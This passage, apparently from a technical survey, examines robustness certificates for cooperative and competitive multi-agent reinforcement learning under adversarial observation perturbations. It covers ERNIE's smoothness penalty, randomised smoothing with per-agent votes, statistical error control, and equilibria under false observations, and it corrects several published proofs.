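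The main existence theorem builds a smooth policy by applying softmax to the optimal action values. Let |A| be the number of actions and κ the desired accuracy. At a temperature of κ/ln|A|, the theorem states that the policy loses at most 2κ/(1 − γ) and that its Lipschitz constant, for the sum of absolute changes in probability, is at most

|A| × ln|A| × L_Q/κ

One step of the proof fails. It requires the total probability of clearly inferior actions to be at most κ, but at this temperature the proof's formula only bounds that probability by 1. The conclusion is still correct because the average value under softmax is at most the temperature times ln|A| below the best action's value. That product is κ here, so the loss is at most κ/(1 − γ).

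### Does the theory carry over to teams?

Bukharin and colleagues remark that their results apply unchanged to cooperative teams if A is the set of joint actions. But that set grows exponentially with the number of agents. Four agents with five actions each have 5⁴ = 625 joint actions, which makes |A| × ln|A| about 4,000. With ten agents, that product is about 157 million.

The factor |A| is avoidable. It comes from adding up the changes in all the action values, although the softmax bound derived earlier depends only on the largest change. Each value changes by at most L_Q times the distance. Dividing by the temperature and applying the ℓ∞ bound gives a Lipschitz constant of

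ln|A| × L_Q/κ

The factor is now 6.4 for four agents, instead of 4,000, and 16 for ten agents. It grows in proportion to the number of agents, n, because ln(5ⁿ) = n × ln 5.

Even the improved constant is too large for a useful certificate. With four agents, γ = 0.99 and L_Q = 100, if the smooth policy may lose 5% of the full range of values (so κ = 0.1), the Lipschitz constant is about 6,400. The reward bound from the previous section is then informative only for perturbations below about 0.000003. A much smoother policy may exist, but this theorem doesn't show that it does.

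A more serious problem is that the softmax policy chooses a joint action, while the agents choose separately. The policy factors into independent policies, one per agent, only if the optimal value is a sum of terms that each depend on one agent's action. An example with two robots shows that the existence theorem is false for teams that need to coordinate.

Suppose two robots meet in an aisle, and each must keep left or right. Both receive the same reading x, between 0 and 1. If both keep left they earn 1 − x, if both keep right they earn x, and if they choose differently they earn −1. The rewards change smoothly with x, and the game ends after one step. A joint softmax policy can shift probability gradually from "both left" to "both right" as x increases and come as close to optimal as desired.

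Robots that choose their actions independently can't earn nearly the best reward in every state if their policies are Lipschitz. Each would have to keep left almost always at x = 0 and almost never at x = 1. The first robot's probability of keeping left changes continuously with x, so it must equal one half at some reading in between. At that reading the robots choose differently half the time, whatever the second robot does, and they earn at least 0.75 less than the best joint action would. This happens for every finite Lipschitz constant. A steeper policy narrows the range of readings affected, which may make the average loss small, but the theorem claims near-optimal reward in every state. Giving both robots the same random number would solve the problem, because they could then switch sides together.

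The theorem carries over to a central controller that sees the whole state and chooses every action. *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) trains such a controller for several agents that collect data from sensors, using a smoothness penalty with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. Agents with only local observations fit the theorem's setting less well, because they may lack the information that the optimal joint policy requires.

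The last part of the theory is a theorem about representing a smooth target policy with a wide enough network. According to the theorem, if every partial derivative of the target up to order α is at most 1, some ReLU network approximates the target with small error and has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant close to 1. That constant should instead be close to √d, where d is the number of inputs, because the function sin(x₁ + … + x_d) satisfies the conditions and has a maximum slope of √d. For the 96 numbers that the Stalker observes, √d is about 9.8.

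The required width is also enormous. It grows like (1/error)^(d/(α − 1)), which is on the order of 10⁹⁶ units for d = 96 inputs, an error of 0.1 and α = 2. In experiments by Bukharin and colleagues, policies with 32 or 64 units per layer deteriorated much more under large disturbances than those with 128 or 256, which performed about as well as each other. That supports using moderately wide networks, though the policies in their particle games had only 64 units per layer.

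### What ERNIE achieved in experiments

Bukharin and colleagues trained most teams in undisturbed environments and tested them under disturbance, over five runs. In the traffic task, four agents controlled the lights on a two-by-two grid of junctions. The table shows average rewards (higher is better) with COMA, a standard method for training teams, as the underlying algorithm.

| Test | COMA | ERNIE without Stackelberg training | ERNIE |
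|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | −93.97 | −83.07 | −78.39 |
| Observation noise of 0.1 | −108.05 | −84.66 | −86.37 |
| Observation noise of 1.0 | −113.24 | −101.37 | −102.45 |
| Car speed of 30 m/s | −108.45 | −91.69 | −91.73 |

ERNIE beat COMA in every row, but much of its advantage was already present without noise. At the larger noise level, its reward fell 24 points from its noise-free level, while COMA's fell 19. The penalty evidently helped the agents learn the task, but this is different from making them insensitive to noise. Stackelberg training gave the best score without noise but no clear benefit when noise was added.

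Bukharin and colleagues also copied the four trained agents onto larger grids. With the algorithm QCOMBO, ERNIE raised the reward from −402 to −217 on a four-by-four grid and from −321 to −153 on a six-by-six grid. With COMA, ERNIE scored slightly below the baseline on both grids (−394 against −384, and −337 against −331), although they write that ERNIE outperformed the baselines. Across ten random initialisations in two disturbed traffic settings, the best runs of all the methods were equally good, but ERNIE had fewer very bad runs.

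The particle games are simple simulations in which agents spread out over landmarks, chase prey, play tag or communicate. The main baseline was MADDPG, which trains each agent's policy using a value estimate based on every agent's actions. ERNIE matched or beat MADDPG at every noise level. The comparison also included M3DDPG, which trains against the worst actions by other agents, and RMA3C, the method of Han and colleagues, which trains against learned observation attacks. M3DDPG also gave some protection against observation noise. ERNIE took about 62% longer to train than MADDPG, while M3DDPG took almost three times as long.

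The mean-field version also kept a higher reward than its baselines under noise in a task where 3 to 30 agents had to spread out. ERNIE improved robustness to Gaussian noise in a drone task where two agents had to fly close together.

Another baseline replaced ERNIE's search with random Gaussian changes. It did well against Gaussian observation noise but badly when the cars' speed changed. However, it drew its changes from a standard normal distribution regardless of ERNIE's budget, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of searching.

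All these observation tests added noise to what the agents saw. None involved a search for the most harmful false reading, so they provide little evidence about the worst case that a certificate covers.

### Harder tests and newer methods

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested ERNIE against an observation attack in StarCraft II. At each step, the attack picks one agent at random and shifts every number in its observation by 0.1, in the direction that lowers the score of its chosen action. All the teams used QMIX, a standard algorithm whose agents take their top-scoring action. The table shows the percentage of games won under this attack.

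| Map | Ordinary QMIX | ERNIE | Trained with random noise | Trained against this attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Marines against 3 Marines | 76.3 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 96.3 |
| 3 Stalkers against 3 Zealots | 67.8 | 75.0 | 78.0 | 98.8 |
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots on each side | 58.3 | 74.7 | 89.3 | 95.7 |

ERNIE improved on ordinary training by 7 to 16 points, but adding random noise to one agent's observation at a time did at least as well. ERNIE's results varied by 9 to 15 points between runs, so only the difference on the third map is convincing. The last column favors its teams, because they faced the type of attack they had trained against.

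Lee, Kang and colleagues also designed an attack that hides teammates from one another by setting parts of their observations to zero, and sometimes replaces their actions. ERNIE won 4% to 7% of games against this attack, compared with 78% to 92% for a team trained on it. A certificate for small perturbations would not have helped, because erasing a teammate can change many numbers in an observation by a large amount.

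Results were similar for attacks on actions. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took control of one agent and then of the agents that came to its aid. Across six maps, a team trained with ERNIE won 50.5% of games, compared with 39.4% for ordinary QMIX and 93.4% for a team trained against the attack.

Newer methods often combine a smoothness penalty with other defences, as Ahmed does for path finding. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Cooperative Self-Driving Vehicles*, Wang, Wang and Aouf (2025) trained three simulated cars to cross junctions. The cars share what their cameras detect, so one false image can mislead all three. The smoothness penalty is √(KL/2), the upper bound on total variation from Pinsker's inequality. The method also predicts collision risk and imposes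 constraints on safety and attack size.

The attack altered the camera images to make the cars accelerate and steer the wrong way. When it hit all three cars, a team trained with the standard algorithm MAPPO reached its goals 40%, 0% and 0% of the time. With risk prediction alone, the rates were 78%, 8% and 70%. The penalty and constraints raised them to 90%, 78% and 84%, without reducing performance when there was no attack.

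Wang and colleagues compared their method with an adapted version of ERNIE at a busier junction. Without an attack, the two methods had similar success rates for two cars, and Wang and colleagues' method had a higher rate for the third (80% against 68%). With all three cars under attack, its success rates were 56%, 58% and 42%, compared with 30%, 18% and 24% for ERNIE. The methods differ in more than their penalties, so these results don't show which penalty is better.

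The theory behind the method doesn't provide a guarantee for the cars. Wang and colleagues state that the loss of value is at most the total variation distance, but they omit the multiplier that depends on rewards and discounting. Total variation never exceeds 1, while a single collision in their task deducts 100 points.

Rankings of these methods may also depend heavily on ordinary training choices. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments on robot hands, drones, traffic and power grids. Better settings, such as a higher learning rate for the value estimate, raised robustness by 35% on average. The same settings improved existing robust methods by 66%, so a small advantage of one penalty over another could be due to tuning. They also found that sharing one network between agents,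 which reduces the computation needed to certify a team, can make the team less robust.

They also found that robustness to one kind of disturbance often does not carry over to another. A team that copes with noise in everyone's actions may fail when one agent's observations are noisy. A certificate avoids this problem only for observation changes within its budget. A certificate for changes of up to 0.1 in every agent's observations would not cover a change of 0.2 in one agent's observations, which is the change Li and colleagues used in their single-agent tests.

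### Performance without proof, and adding a proof later

One argument for penalties is that they often perform better than certified methods. A built-in bound limits the policy's slope everywhere, including where a sharp response is correct, as it may be when two robots meet at a crossing. A penalty lets the policy stay steep where the reward justifies it. The argument is reasonable, but none of these team experiments includes a policy with a built-in bound for comparison. For single agents, SortRL's Atari results are evidence against it.

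The two approaches are also compatible, because anyone with access to the trained weights can compute a bound after training. The networks in ERNIE's experiments have 64 or 256 units per hidden layer, which is small enough for LipSDP. The margin rule and the limits on total variation given earlier would then apply to the trained team.

ERNIE's training doesn't ensure that this bound is small. In the earlier example of two hidden units that cancel each other out, ERNIE's penalty is 0, but neither the product of layer norms nor LipSDP gives a bound of 0. A designer who wants a useful certificate should therefore penalise the computed bound itself, as Wu, Jin and colleagues do.

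Another option is to replace ERNIE's search with bound propagation, so that the penalty overestimates the largest change instead of underestimating it. Each training observation would then have a valid certificate, but only for the weights used to compute it. Because the weights change until training ends and a deployed team meets new observations, the agents would have to repeat the calculation as they act.

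## Can random noise on the observations certify a cooperative team?

Randomised smoothing gives a Lipschitz bound without using the network's weights. The agent adds random noise to its observation before passing it to the network, and the noise alone limits how much a small perturbation can change the action distribution.

### Why noise gives a Lipschitz bound

Suppose an agent adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in its observation and then acts on the result. A false reading δ moves the centre of the noisy observation's distribution but leaves its shape alone. The distributions with and without the attack are therefore two identical Gaussians whose centres lie ‖δ‖ apart, where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of δ. The network cannot make them easier to tell apart, because every event about the action is also an event about the noisy observation. This gives

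total variation ≤ 2Φ(‖δ‖/(2σ)) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The bound holds for any network, even one that always takes its top-scoring action and so has no finite Lipschitz constant without the noise. The right-hand side is at most ‖δ‖/(σ√(2π)), so the noisy policy has a Lipschitz bound of about 0.4/σ.

With σ = 0.1 and a change of 0.02, total variation is at most 0.08. If four agents each add their own noise, their noisy observations form one Gaussian vector. Four changes of length 0.02 combine into one of length √4 × 0.02 = 0.04, so the joint bound is 0.16, half the sum of the four individual bounds.

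This generality requires a lot of noise. In the running example, the softmax policy's total variation bound was 0.053 for a perturbation of 0.05. Matching that bound for an arbitrary network takes a σ of about 0.38. Across the 96 numbers that the Stalker observes, such noise has a typical length of 3.7, about 75 times the length of the perturbation.

### One noisy copy or a vote

An agent that acts on a single noisy copy behaves randomly even when nobody attacks it. It can instead process thousands of noisy copies and take the action that most of them lead to. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved a tight certificate for this vote in 2019, for image classifiers. If a share p of the noisy copies leads to some action, an attack of length r leaves that action a share of at least

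Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The action keeps its majority while r is below σ × Φ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.128. This is another margin rule: Φ⁻¹(p) takes the place of the logit and has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ.

The agent must estimate p from a finite sample, which limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the true share could be as low as 0.9995 at 99% confidence, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.3σ.

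Voting also helps agents coordinate. Suppose the two robots that must keep to the same side of an aisle each have a network that chooses left when the shared reading x is below 0.5. If each robot acts on its own noisy copy, they choose different sides half the time at x = 0.5. If they vote with σ = 0.1, about 54% of the copies fall below 0.5 at x = 0.49, so both robots keep left. The certified radius there is only 0.01, the distance to the switching point. Robots that shared a single noise draw would also choose the same side, but the joint bound of 0.16 would no longer hold, for the same reason it failed when two robots shared a coin flip.

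### Certifying the total reward

An agent can do well without a certificate for every action. In Pong, a wrong move matters little while the ball is far from the paddle. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) therefore certifies the expected total reward of a single agent that acts on one noisy copy of its observation at each step. The attacker has a budget B for the whole episode, meaning that the squared ℓ2 norms of all its perturbations sum to at most B². It can save this budget for the steps that matter most.

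If the agent achieves some result, such as winning, with probability p without an attack, it does so with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ) under any attack. For example, a 99% chance of winning cannot fall below about 91% when B = σ.

The formula is the same as for a classifier, but the classifier's proof does not cover an attacker that adapts. An attacker of a classifier chooses δ without knowing the noise. In an episode, the agent's first action reveals something about its first noise draw, and the attacker can use that to choose the second perturbation. For example, it might push the second reading up only when the first noisy reading was high. The attacked observations then no longer follow a shifted Gaussian, which the proof assumes.

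Kumar and colleagues first show that the attacker gains nothing by choosing at random. They then work backwards through the episode. Once the earlier events are fixed, the worst-case probability depends only on the combined length of the remaining perturbations, so they can move the remaining budget one step earlier without weakening the attack. Repeating this puts the whole budget into the first number of the first observation, so the attacked distribution is again a shifted Gaussian. The bound is tight because it is reached in a one-step game where the agent takes the good action only when the first number of its noisy observation is below a threshold.

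The chain rule for KL divergence gives nearly the same guarantee as the theorem of Kumar and colleagues, with less work. The noise limits the divergence over the episode to B²/(2σ²), even for an adaptive attacker, so total variation is at most B/(2σ) by Pinsker's inequality. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues implies a limit of 2Φ(B/(2σ)) − 1, which is about a fifth smaller for small budgets.

To compute a certificate, Kumar and colleagues play 10,000 noisy episodes without an attack and record each episode's total reward. They apply the formula to the probability of exceeding each reward level and combine the results into a lower bound on the average reward that holds with 95% confidence. In pole balancing and a one-goal version of Pong, this bound exceeded the reward undefended agents earned under attack. For the four main tasks, 10,000 episodes take about 20 minutes to four hours on one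 graphics processor. The deployed agent needs only one network evaluation per step.

The method also handles agents that remember earlier observations, because the attack and the noise are added to each video frame once and stay there. But it gave no useful certificate for a full game of Pong, which ends when one side scores 21 points. The bound allows for one perturbation ruining all later rewards, whereas each new round of Pong depends only slightly on the last.

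The theorem extends to teams, although Kumar and colleagues leave multi-agent settings to future work. If every member adds independent noise, the team can be treated as one agent whose observation combines those of all its members. With m attacked agents, H steps and a limit of ε per agent at each step, the total perturbation budget is B = ε√(m × H). Wu and colleagues use the single-agent version, ε√H, in their own bounds on total reward, which treat the perturbations as a fixed sequence. For four robots, 64 steps and ε = 0.02, B is 0.32. With noise of σ = 0.1, a team that succeeds 99% of the time without an attack is certified to succeed at least 19% of the time under attack.

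Later work builds on the same use of noise. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also certifies the average total reward, by describing an attack as a change in the probability distribution of observations. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) keeps the certificate of Kumar and colleagues but trains a single agent to widen the gap between the values of its two best actions under noise. Widening this gap during ordinary value learning made the agent overestimate its future rewards. CAMP therefore trains a second network in the usual way, and the agent's network copies the second network's choices while widening its own gaps.

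In one pole-balancing test with σ = 0.4, CAMP doubled the certified reward for total budgets between 0.2 and 1. The gains on Atari games were smaller, and training took about twice as long in five of six tasks. CAMP works only with discrete actions. It also did not remove near-ties. Over 10,000 pole-balancing games, the smallest gap between the two best actions was 0 after ordinary noisy training and at most 0.0002 with CAMP. A certificate for every action would fail at a near-tie, but a certificate for total reward may still be useful.

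### A separate vote for each agent

*Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Mu, Ruan and colleagues, applies the vote to teams. The agents train with QMIX or VDN, a simpler method that sums the agents' value estimates.

Mu and colleagues count each agent's votes separately. At each step, their program draws 10,000 noisy samples, finds every agent's most frequent action and computes a radius for each agent from that action's vote share. The team's radius is the smallest of these. A single vote on the team's joint action would work poorly. If each of four agents takes its usual action in 90% of the noisy samples, all four do so together in only 66% of them. With ten agents the figure is 35%, so there may be no majority.

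The attacker may perturb every agent's observation by up to this radius at once. The radius does not shrink with the square root of the team's size, because no agent's action changes and there are no effects to add up. With σ = 0.1, four separate votes of 90% give each agent a radius of 0.128. A joint vote of 66% would certify a radius of only 0.040 for the four agents' combined perturbations.

A robot that chooses 50 actions a second would need 500,000 network evaluations a second to repeat the vote as it moves.

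### How statistical errors add up

Each radius relies on a statistical test with error probability α, so the chance of at least one error among N agents can be as high as N × α. With α = 0.01, as in the team experiments, that is up to 4% for four agents at one step. Over 100 steps, the four agents need 400 tests. If each test independently had a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 98%.

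A standard remedy divides α by the number of tests, N. Mu and colleagues consider this too conservative and instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of errors among the certificates issued. Each agent's test produces a p-value, the probability of a vote at least this one-sided if the action had no true majority. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/N, then certifies the agents with the k smallest p-values. For p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.2 and α = 0.01, it certifies three agents, while dividing α by four would certify only one.

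A team certificate is false if any member's certificate is false, so the average share of errors is the wrong quantity for it. Suppose the procedure certifies four agents at every step, and exactly one of the four certificates is false at 4% of the steps. The average share of errors is then 1%, which meets the procedure's guarantee, but the team certificate is false 4% of the time, which is no better than the limit without any correction.

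The stricter remedy would also have had little effect on the certificates. With 10,000 samples, an uncorrected test at α = 0.01 requires a vote share of about 51.2%, and a test corrected for 400 comparisons requires 52.0%. Agents with vote shares between those figures have radii of at most 0.05σ, so losing their certificates hardly matters. The vote shares used to compute the radii need the same correction, and the false discovery procedure does not provide it. For an agent with 90% of the votes, this correction reduces the radius by about 2%.

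### Weighting agents by importance

Mu and colleagues also multiply each p-value by an importance factor, because some agents' actions barely affect the team's reward. The factor is the estimated team value of the agent's current action minus the average value of the actions it takes under noise, with the other agents' actions held fixed.

Suppose 51% of an agent's votes are for left and 49% are for right. The p-value is then about 0.023. The table shows the factor's effect in three cases.

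| Team value of left | Team value of right | Importance factor | Weighted p-value | Certified at 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4.9 | 0.11 | No |
| 10 | 9.9 | 0.049 | 0.001 | Yes |
| 0 | 10 | −4.9 | −0.11 | Yes |

In the second case, the agent passes because its choice hardly matters, although the evidence that "left" has a majority is no stronger. In the third, it passes because its usual action is the worse one. A weighted p-value is no longer a probability, so the false discovery guarantee needs a further proof. The result also depends on the units of reward, since expressing rewards in cents instead of dollars multiplies every factor by 100.

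The method excludes agents that fail the test and takes the smallest radius among the rest as the team's radius. Under Mu and colleagues' formula, a small factor makes an agent more likely to pass, so the method excludes important agents with close votes, although they report that it ignores the radii of agents with little impact. If three robots each have a radius of 0.03 and a fourth, whose choice decides who crosses first, fails the test, the reported team radius is 0.03, even though a much smaller perturbation might change the fourth robot's action.

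Leaving out an unimportant agent is also risky. A trained network estimates the factor for one decision, but a different action can move that agent into another's path a few steps later. With the agent left out, the certificate covers only the other agents' actions at the current step and guarantees nothing about the team's reward.

### Searching for the lowest team reward

Mu and colleagues adapt a search that Wu and colleagues developed for single agents to bound the team's reward. If an agent's action passes the test, the search follows that action. Otherwise it follows the agent's two most frequent actions. Every combination of the agents' options starts a new branch. The certified reward is the lowest total reward at the end of any branch, and it holds for perturbations up to the smallest radius found during the search.

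Following two actions may not be enough. The program computes the radius from the two actions' combined vote share, which ensures only that together they keep more than half the votes. Suppose three actions have shares of 40%, 38% and 22%. The first two have 78% combined, so the reported radius is 0.77σ. But the third action can win with just over a third of the votes if the other two split the rest evenly, and the smoothing bound rules this out only for perturbations up to 0.34σ. If the third action won, the search would miss the branch that the attacked agent takes. This problem does not arise when there are only two possible actions.

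The search also needs a simulator that can return to earlier states. The environment must be deterministic, because the search tries each joint action only once from a given state. The result covers only one starting state. If two agents each have a close vote between two actions at each of ten steps, there are 4¹⁰ branches, or about a million, and every new state requires another 10,000 noisy samples. The search can abandon a branch once its reward exceeds the lowest total found so far, but only if rewards are never negative.

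Mu and colleagues ran their tests on two small grid games, Checkers with two agents and Switch with four. An online appendix adds a traffic junction with up to ten agents. The table gives the certified radius at three noise levels, with the certified team reward in brackets.

| Game and training method | σ = 0.03 | σ = 0.06 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers, VDN | 0.0117 (79.84) | 0.0221 (79.84) | 0.0309 (79.84) |
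| Checkers, QMIX | 0.0144 (19.96) | 0.0369 (19.96) | 0.0384 (19.96) |
| Switch, VDN | 0.0147 (19.4) | 0.284 (14.4) | 0.036 (14) |
| Switch, QMIX | 0.0173 (−20) | 0.0233 (−20) | 0.038 (−20) |

The entry 0.284 is almost certainly a misprint for 0.0284. With 10,000 samples and σ = 0.06, even a unanimous vote cannot certify a radius above about 0.20. The other radii lie between about 0.01 and 0.04.

In ten of the twelve cases, the certified reward equals the reward the team earned under an actual attack, so the bound could not have been higher. A certified team may still be a bad one. In Switch, the QMIX team's certified reward is −20 at every noise level, while the VDN team earned up to 19.4. In Checkers, VDN earned about four times as much as QMIX but had smaller radii, and one of its two agents was much less robust than the other. Mu and colleagues suggest that VDN lets one agent settle for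 a simple strategy once its partner has learned a useful one.

On the single-agent game Freeway, their method gave higher certified rewards than Wu and colleagues' method, which averages action values instead of counting votes.

### What the noise cost in path finding

Ahmed's experiment with four robots shows how much a vote can reduce performance. Ahmed first trained the robots on a mix of clean and attacked observations and penalized them for changing their action probabilities under small perturbations. The attacks came from a frozen copy of the ordinary policy, because the robots' choices became almost deterministic when the attacker kept adapting to them. Ahmed then continued the training with an extra term that rewards a larger certified radius. For comparison, Ahmed trained a separate network to copy the attack-trained robots' actions while enlarging its certified radius.

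| Training | Success without attack | Lowest success in 21 attacked settings | Average certified radius of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| With attacks | 96.7% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| With attacks, then the radius term | 95.0% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| Copy trained for a large radius | 57.5% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

The 59.2% and 77.5% success rates are not certified, because they are for the deployed networks, which do not vote. When Ahmed made the robots act by the vote, with σ = 0.10, success without an attack fell to about 65% regardless of how they had been trained, which Ahmed considers impractical for path finding. Part of the drop may be because the robots collected their training experience on clean observations, whereas Kumar and colleagues also add the noise during training.

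The network with the largest radius was the least robust in use. Its radius of 0.207 is close to the maximum of about 0.22 that Ahmed's 500 samples can certify. Ahmed attributes its poor performance to situations that the robots it copied had never encountered. The radii are also averages over 1,500 sampled observations, whereas certifying the team would require the smallest radius among the four robots at each of up to 64 steps.

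Even that certificate would not cover the attacks in the experiment. Each robot observes 75 numbers, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.20 allows an ℓ2 change of 0.20 × √75 ≈ 1.73, about twelve times the average radius of 0.141. Certifying a change of that size by vote would require noise with σ of about 0.56, even if 99.9% of the noisy copies agreed. Empty cells are encoded as 0 and occupied cells as 1, so that much noise would push almost one in five empty cells above 0.5.

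## What does the guarantee mean when other agents are opponents?

The bounds on lost reward compare two runs, and assume that every other agent keeps the same policy in both. That is reasonable for teammates with fixed policies, but an opponent may notice that a player is acting oddly and look for a better response. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the guarantee still holds if the opponent adapts, but it can fail when the players' interests conflict only partly.

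### A cost that holds against every opponent

Once the opponent's policy ν is fixed, the player faces an ordinary decision process, because the opponent's moves are just another part of the environment. Let V(π, ν) be the player's expected total reward with policy π, and let π̃ be its behaviour when an attacker perturbs its observations. Suppose the attack costs at most η, whoever the opponent is:

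V(π̃, ν) ≥ V(π, ν) − η for every ν

The player's worst-case value is the lowest V that any opponent can force. V(π, ν) is never below the worst-case value of π, so V(π̃, ν) is never below that value minus η. This holds for every ν, including the best reply to π̃, so the worst-case value falls by at most η. Exploitability is the value of the game under optimal play minus the player's worst-case value. The attack does not change the value under optimal play, so exploitability rises by at most η. An opponent who cooperates with the attacker cannot exceed these bounds, because the inequality holds for every combination of opponent and permitted perturbation.

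Matching pennies shows why η has to hold against every opponent. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Showing each side half the time guarantees the first player an average of 0. In the running example, a false reading can raise the first player's probability of heads to 0.553. An opponent who always shows tails then wins 0.106 per round on average, which is the total variation distance of 0.053 times the payoff range of 2. But an opponent who shows each side half the time still averages 0, so a test against that opponent would show no damage.

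The general bounds on lost reward supply a suitable η. Because they assume nothing about the environment, they are loose for teams, but the same bound holds for every opponent. In the running example, the divergence over a whole run implies that the probability of winning falls by at most 0.053√t after t decisions, or 12 percentage points in a game of five decisions and 53 points in a game of 100.

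Some of the tighter bounds do not hold against opponents. Averaging the total variation distance over the states the player normally visits is no longer safe, because an opponent can steer the game towards states where two actions are closely matched. A bound that relies on the player recovering from a mistake with little loss has to hold even when the opponent tries to prevent the recovery.

### When both players receive false observations

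Suppose attacks cost the first player at most η₁ and the second at most η₂, each against every opponent. The useful measure is then the two-sided exploitability that Zhou and Wei (2026), in *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, define for a pair of policies:

(the most that any policy could earn against ν) − (the least that any opponent could hold π to)

In a two-player zero-sum game, the duality gap is the first player's payoff when it plays a best reply to the second, minus its payoff when the second plays a best reply to it. The gap is zero when the pair is in equilibrium. The attack on the second player raises the first term by at most η₂, and the attack on the first player lowers the second term by at most η₁, so the gap grows by at most η₁ + η₂. If the players started in equilibrium, neither could gain more than η₁ + η₂ by switching to a best reply.

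The score between the two attacked players is a poor substitute for this measure. Zhou and Wei warn that a bound on how far a pair's result falls short of the game's value does not certify that the pair is at an equilibrium. For example, two players who always choose rock in rock-paper-scissors draw every round, so their average result is the same as that of equilibrium players, but either could win every round by switching to paper.

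Planning against attacks on both players is harder than measuring their effect, because the game stops being zero-sum. If the game's value is 0 and each player prepares to lose 0.1 to its own attacker, each plans for a value of −0.1, and the two values sum to −0.2 instead of 0. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (Roch and Wang, 2026) describes the same effect when transitions, rather than observations, are uncertain.

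### When interests conflict only in part

Suppose two robots from different companies share a warehouse. Each can either help lift a heavy crate, which takes two robots, or carry a box alone. The table lists robot 1's reward first, then robot 2's.

| | Robot 2 lifts | Robot 2 carries a box |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 lifts | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Robot 1 carries a box | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Carrying a box always earns robot 2 a reward of 3. Lifting earns it an expected reward of 4 times the probability that robot 1 lifts, so lifting is better when that probability is above 0.75.

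Robot 1 lifts with probability 0.76, so robot 2 lifts too, and robot 1 earns 3.76 on average. A false reading then lowers robot 1's probability of lifting to 0.74. If robot 2 does not react, robot 1 earns 3.74, a loss of 0.02. But robot 2's best reply is now to carry a box, and robot 1 then earns only 0.78. The loss is 2.98, about 150 times what a bound that assumes a fixed partner would give.

The change can also determine which equilibrium the robots learn. "Both lift" and "both carry a box" are Nash equilibria of this game. If the robots take turns choosing their best replies, starting with robot 2, they end up lifting together and earning 4 each when the probability is 0.76, but carrying boxes and earning 3 each when it is 0.74.

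This is consistent with the worst-case argument, which does not depend on the opponent's rewards. Robot 1's worst-case value was only 0.72 before the attack, because robot 2 could always have carried a box, and it is 0.78 afterwards. A guarantee about the worst-case value is useful in a zero-sum game because the opponent wants to hold the player to that value. Here robot 2 had no reason to do so before the attack, so we can infer little from the guarantee about what robot 1 will earn.

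A certificate can still help if robot 2's preference is strong enough. With a certified total variation of 0.053, robot 2's best reply cannot change as long as robot 1 normally lifts with a probability above 0.803. Applying this margin rule requires knowing robot 2's rewards. In a longer game, it would also require a bound on how robot 1's behaviour affects robot 2's future rewards.

### Do equilibria exist under false observations?

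The agents could instead choose policies that account for the attacks from the start. But as with single agents, there may be no policy that is best from every starting state.

Han and colleagues demonstrate this with a two-agent game with two states. In the first state, both agents earn 1 if they choose the same action. In the second, they earn 1 if they choose different actions. The adversaries can report either state to either agent, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. To be certain of a return of 100 from the second state, the agents have to choose different actions whatever they observe, which also keeps them in that state. The same policy earns nothing in the first state, so they are certain of nothing if they start there. Agents that choose at random can expect 50 from either state, so no joint policy is best from both.

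Han and colleagues propose a robust agent policy, which maximizes the average worst-case value across starting states, weighted by the probability of starting in each. If this game always starts in the second state, always choosing different actions is a robust agent policy. When there are finitely many states and actions and the agents share one reward, such a policy always exists, because the weighted average changes continuously with the policy and the set of policies is closed and bounded.

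The proof that a robust Nash equilibrium may not exist is flawed, because the game it uses does have one. In this variant of the same game, if both agents ignore their observations and flip fair coins, their actions match half the time. Neither agent can change that rate alone, and false observations have no effect.

A simpler example does prove the point. A single robot is in one of two situations and stays in it. In the first, going left earns 1 per step and going right earns nothing. In the second, the rewards are reversed. The adversary can report either situation. In a robust equilibrium, the robot cannot gain by changing its policy, whichever situation it starts in. Always going left earns the full reward in the first situation and always going right earns it in the second, so the equilibrium policy has to earn the full reward in both, whatever the adversary reports. The first situation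 then requires going left after either report, and the second requires going right after either report, so no policy can satisfy both.

This example also contradicts a published existence theorem. He, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*, define a robust equilibrium in essentially the same way and state that one exists under five assumptions:

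- Rewards are bounded.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time.
- In each state, the adversary's actions correspond one to one with the possible false readings.
- All agents share one reward.

The robot with two situations meets all five, and He and colleagues explicitly include the single-agent case. Their proof finds a solution for each true state separately, then combines the solutions into one policy. But two true states can produce the same reading and require different actions. Han and colleagues point out this kind of conflict in their appendix. The conflict does not arise in the two-agent game He and colleagues used to test their learning algorithm, because choosing at random is an equilibrium in that game. The algorithm reached a value of 49.99, compared with the theoretical 50.

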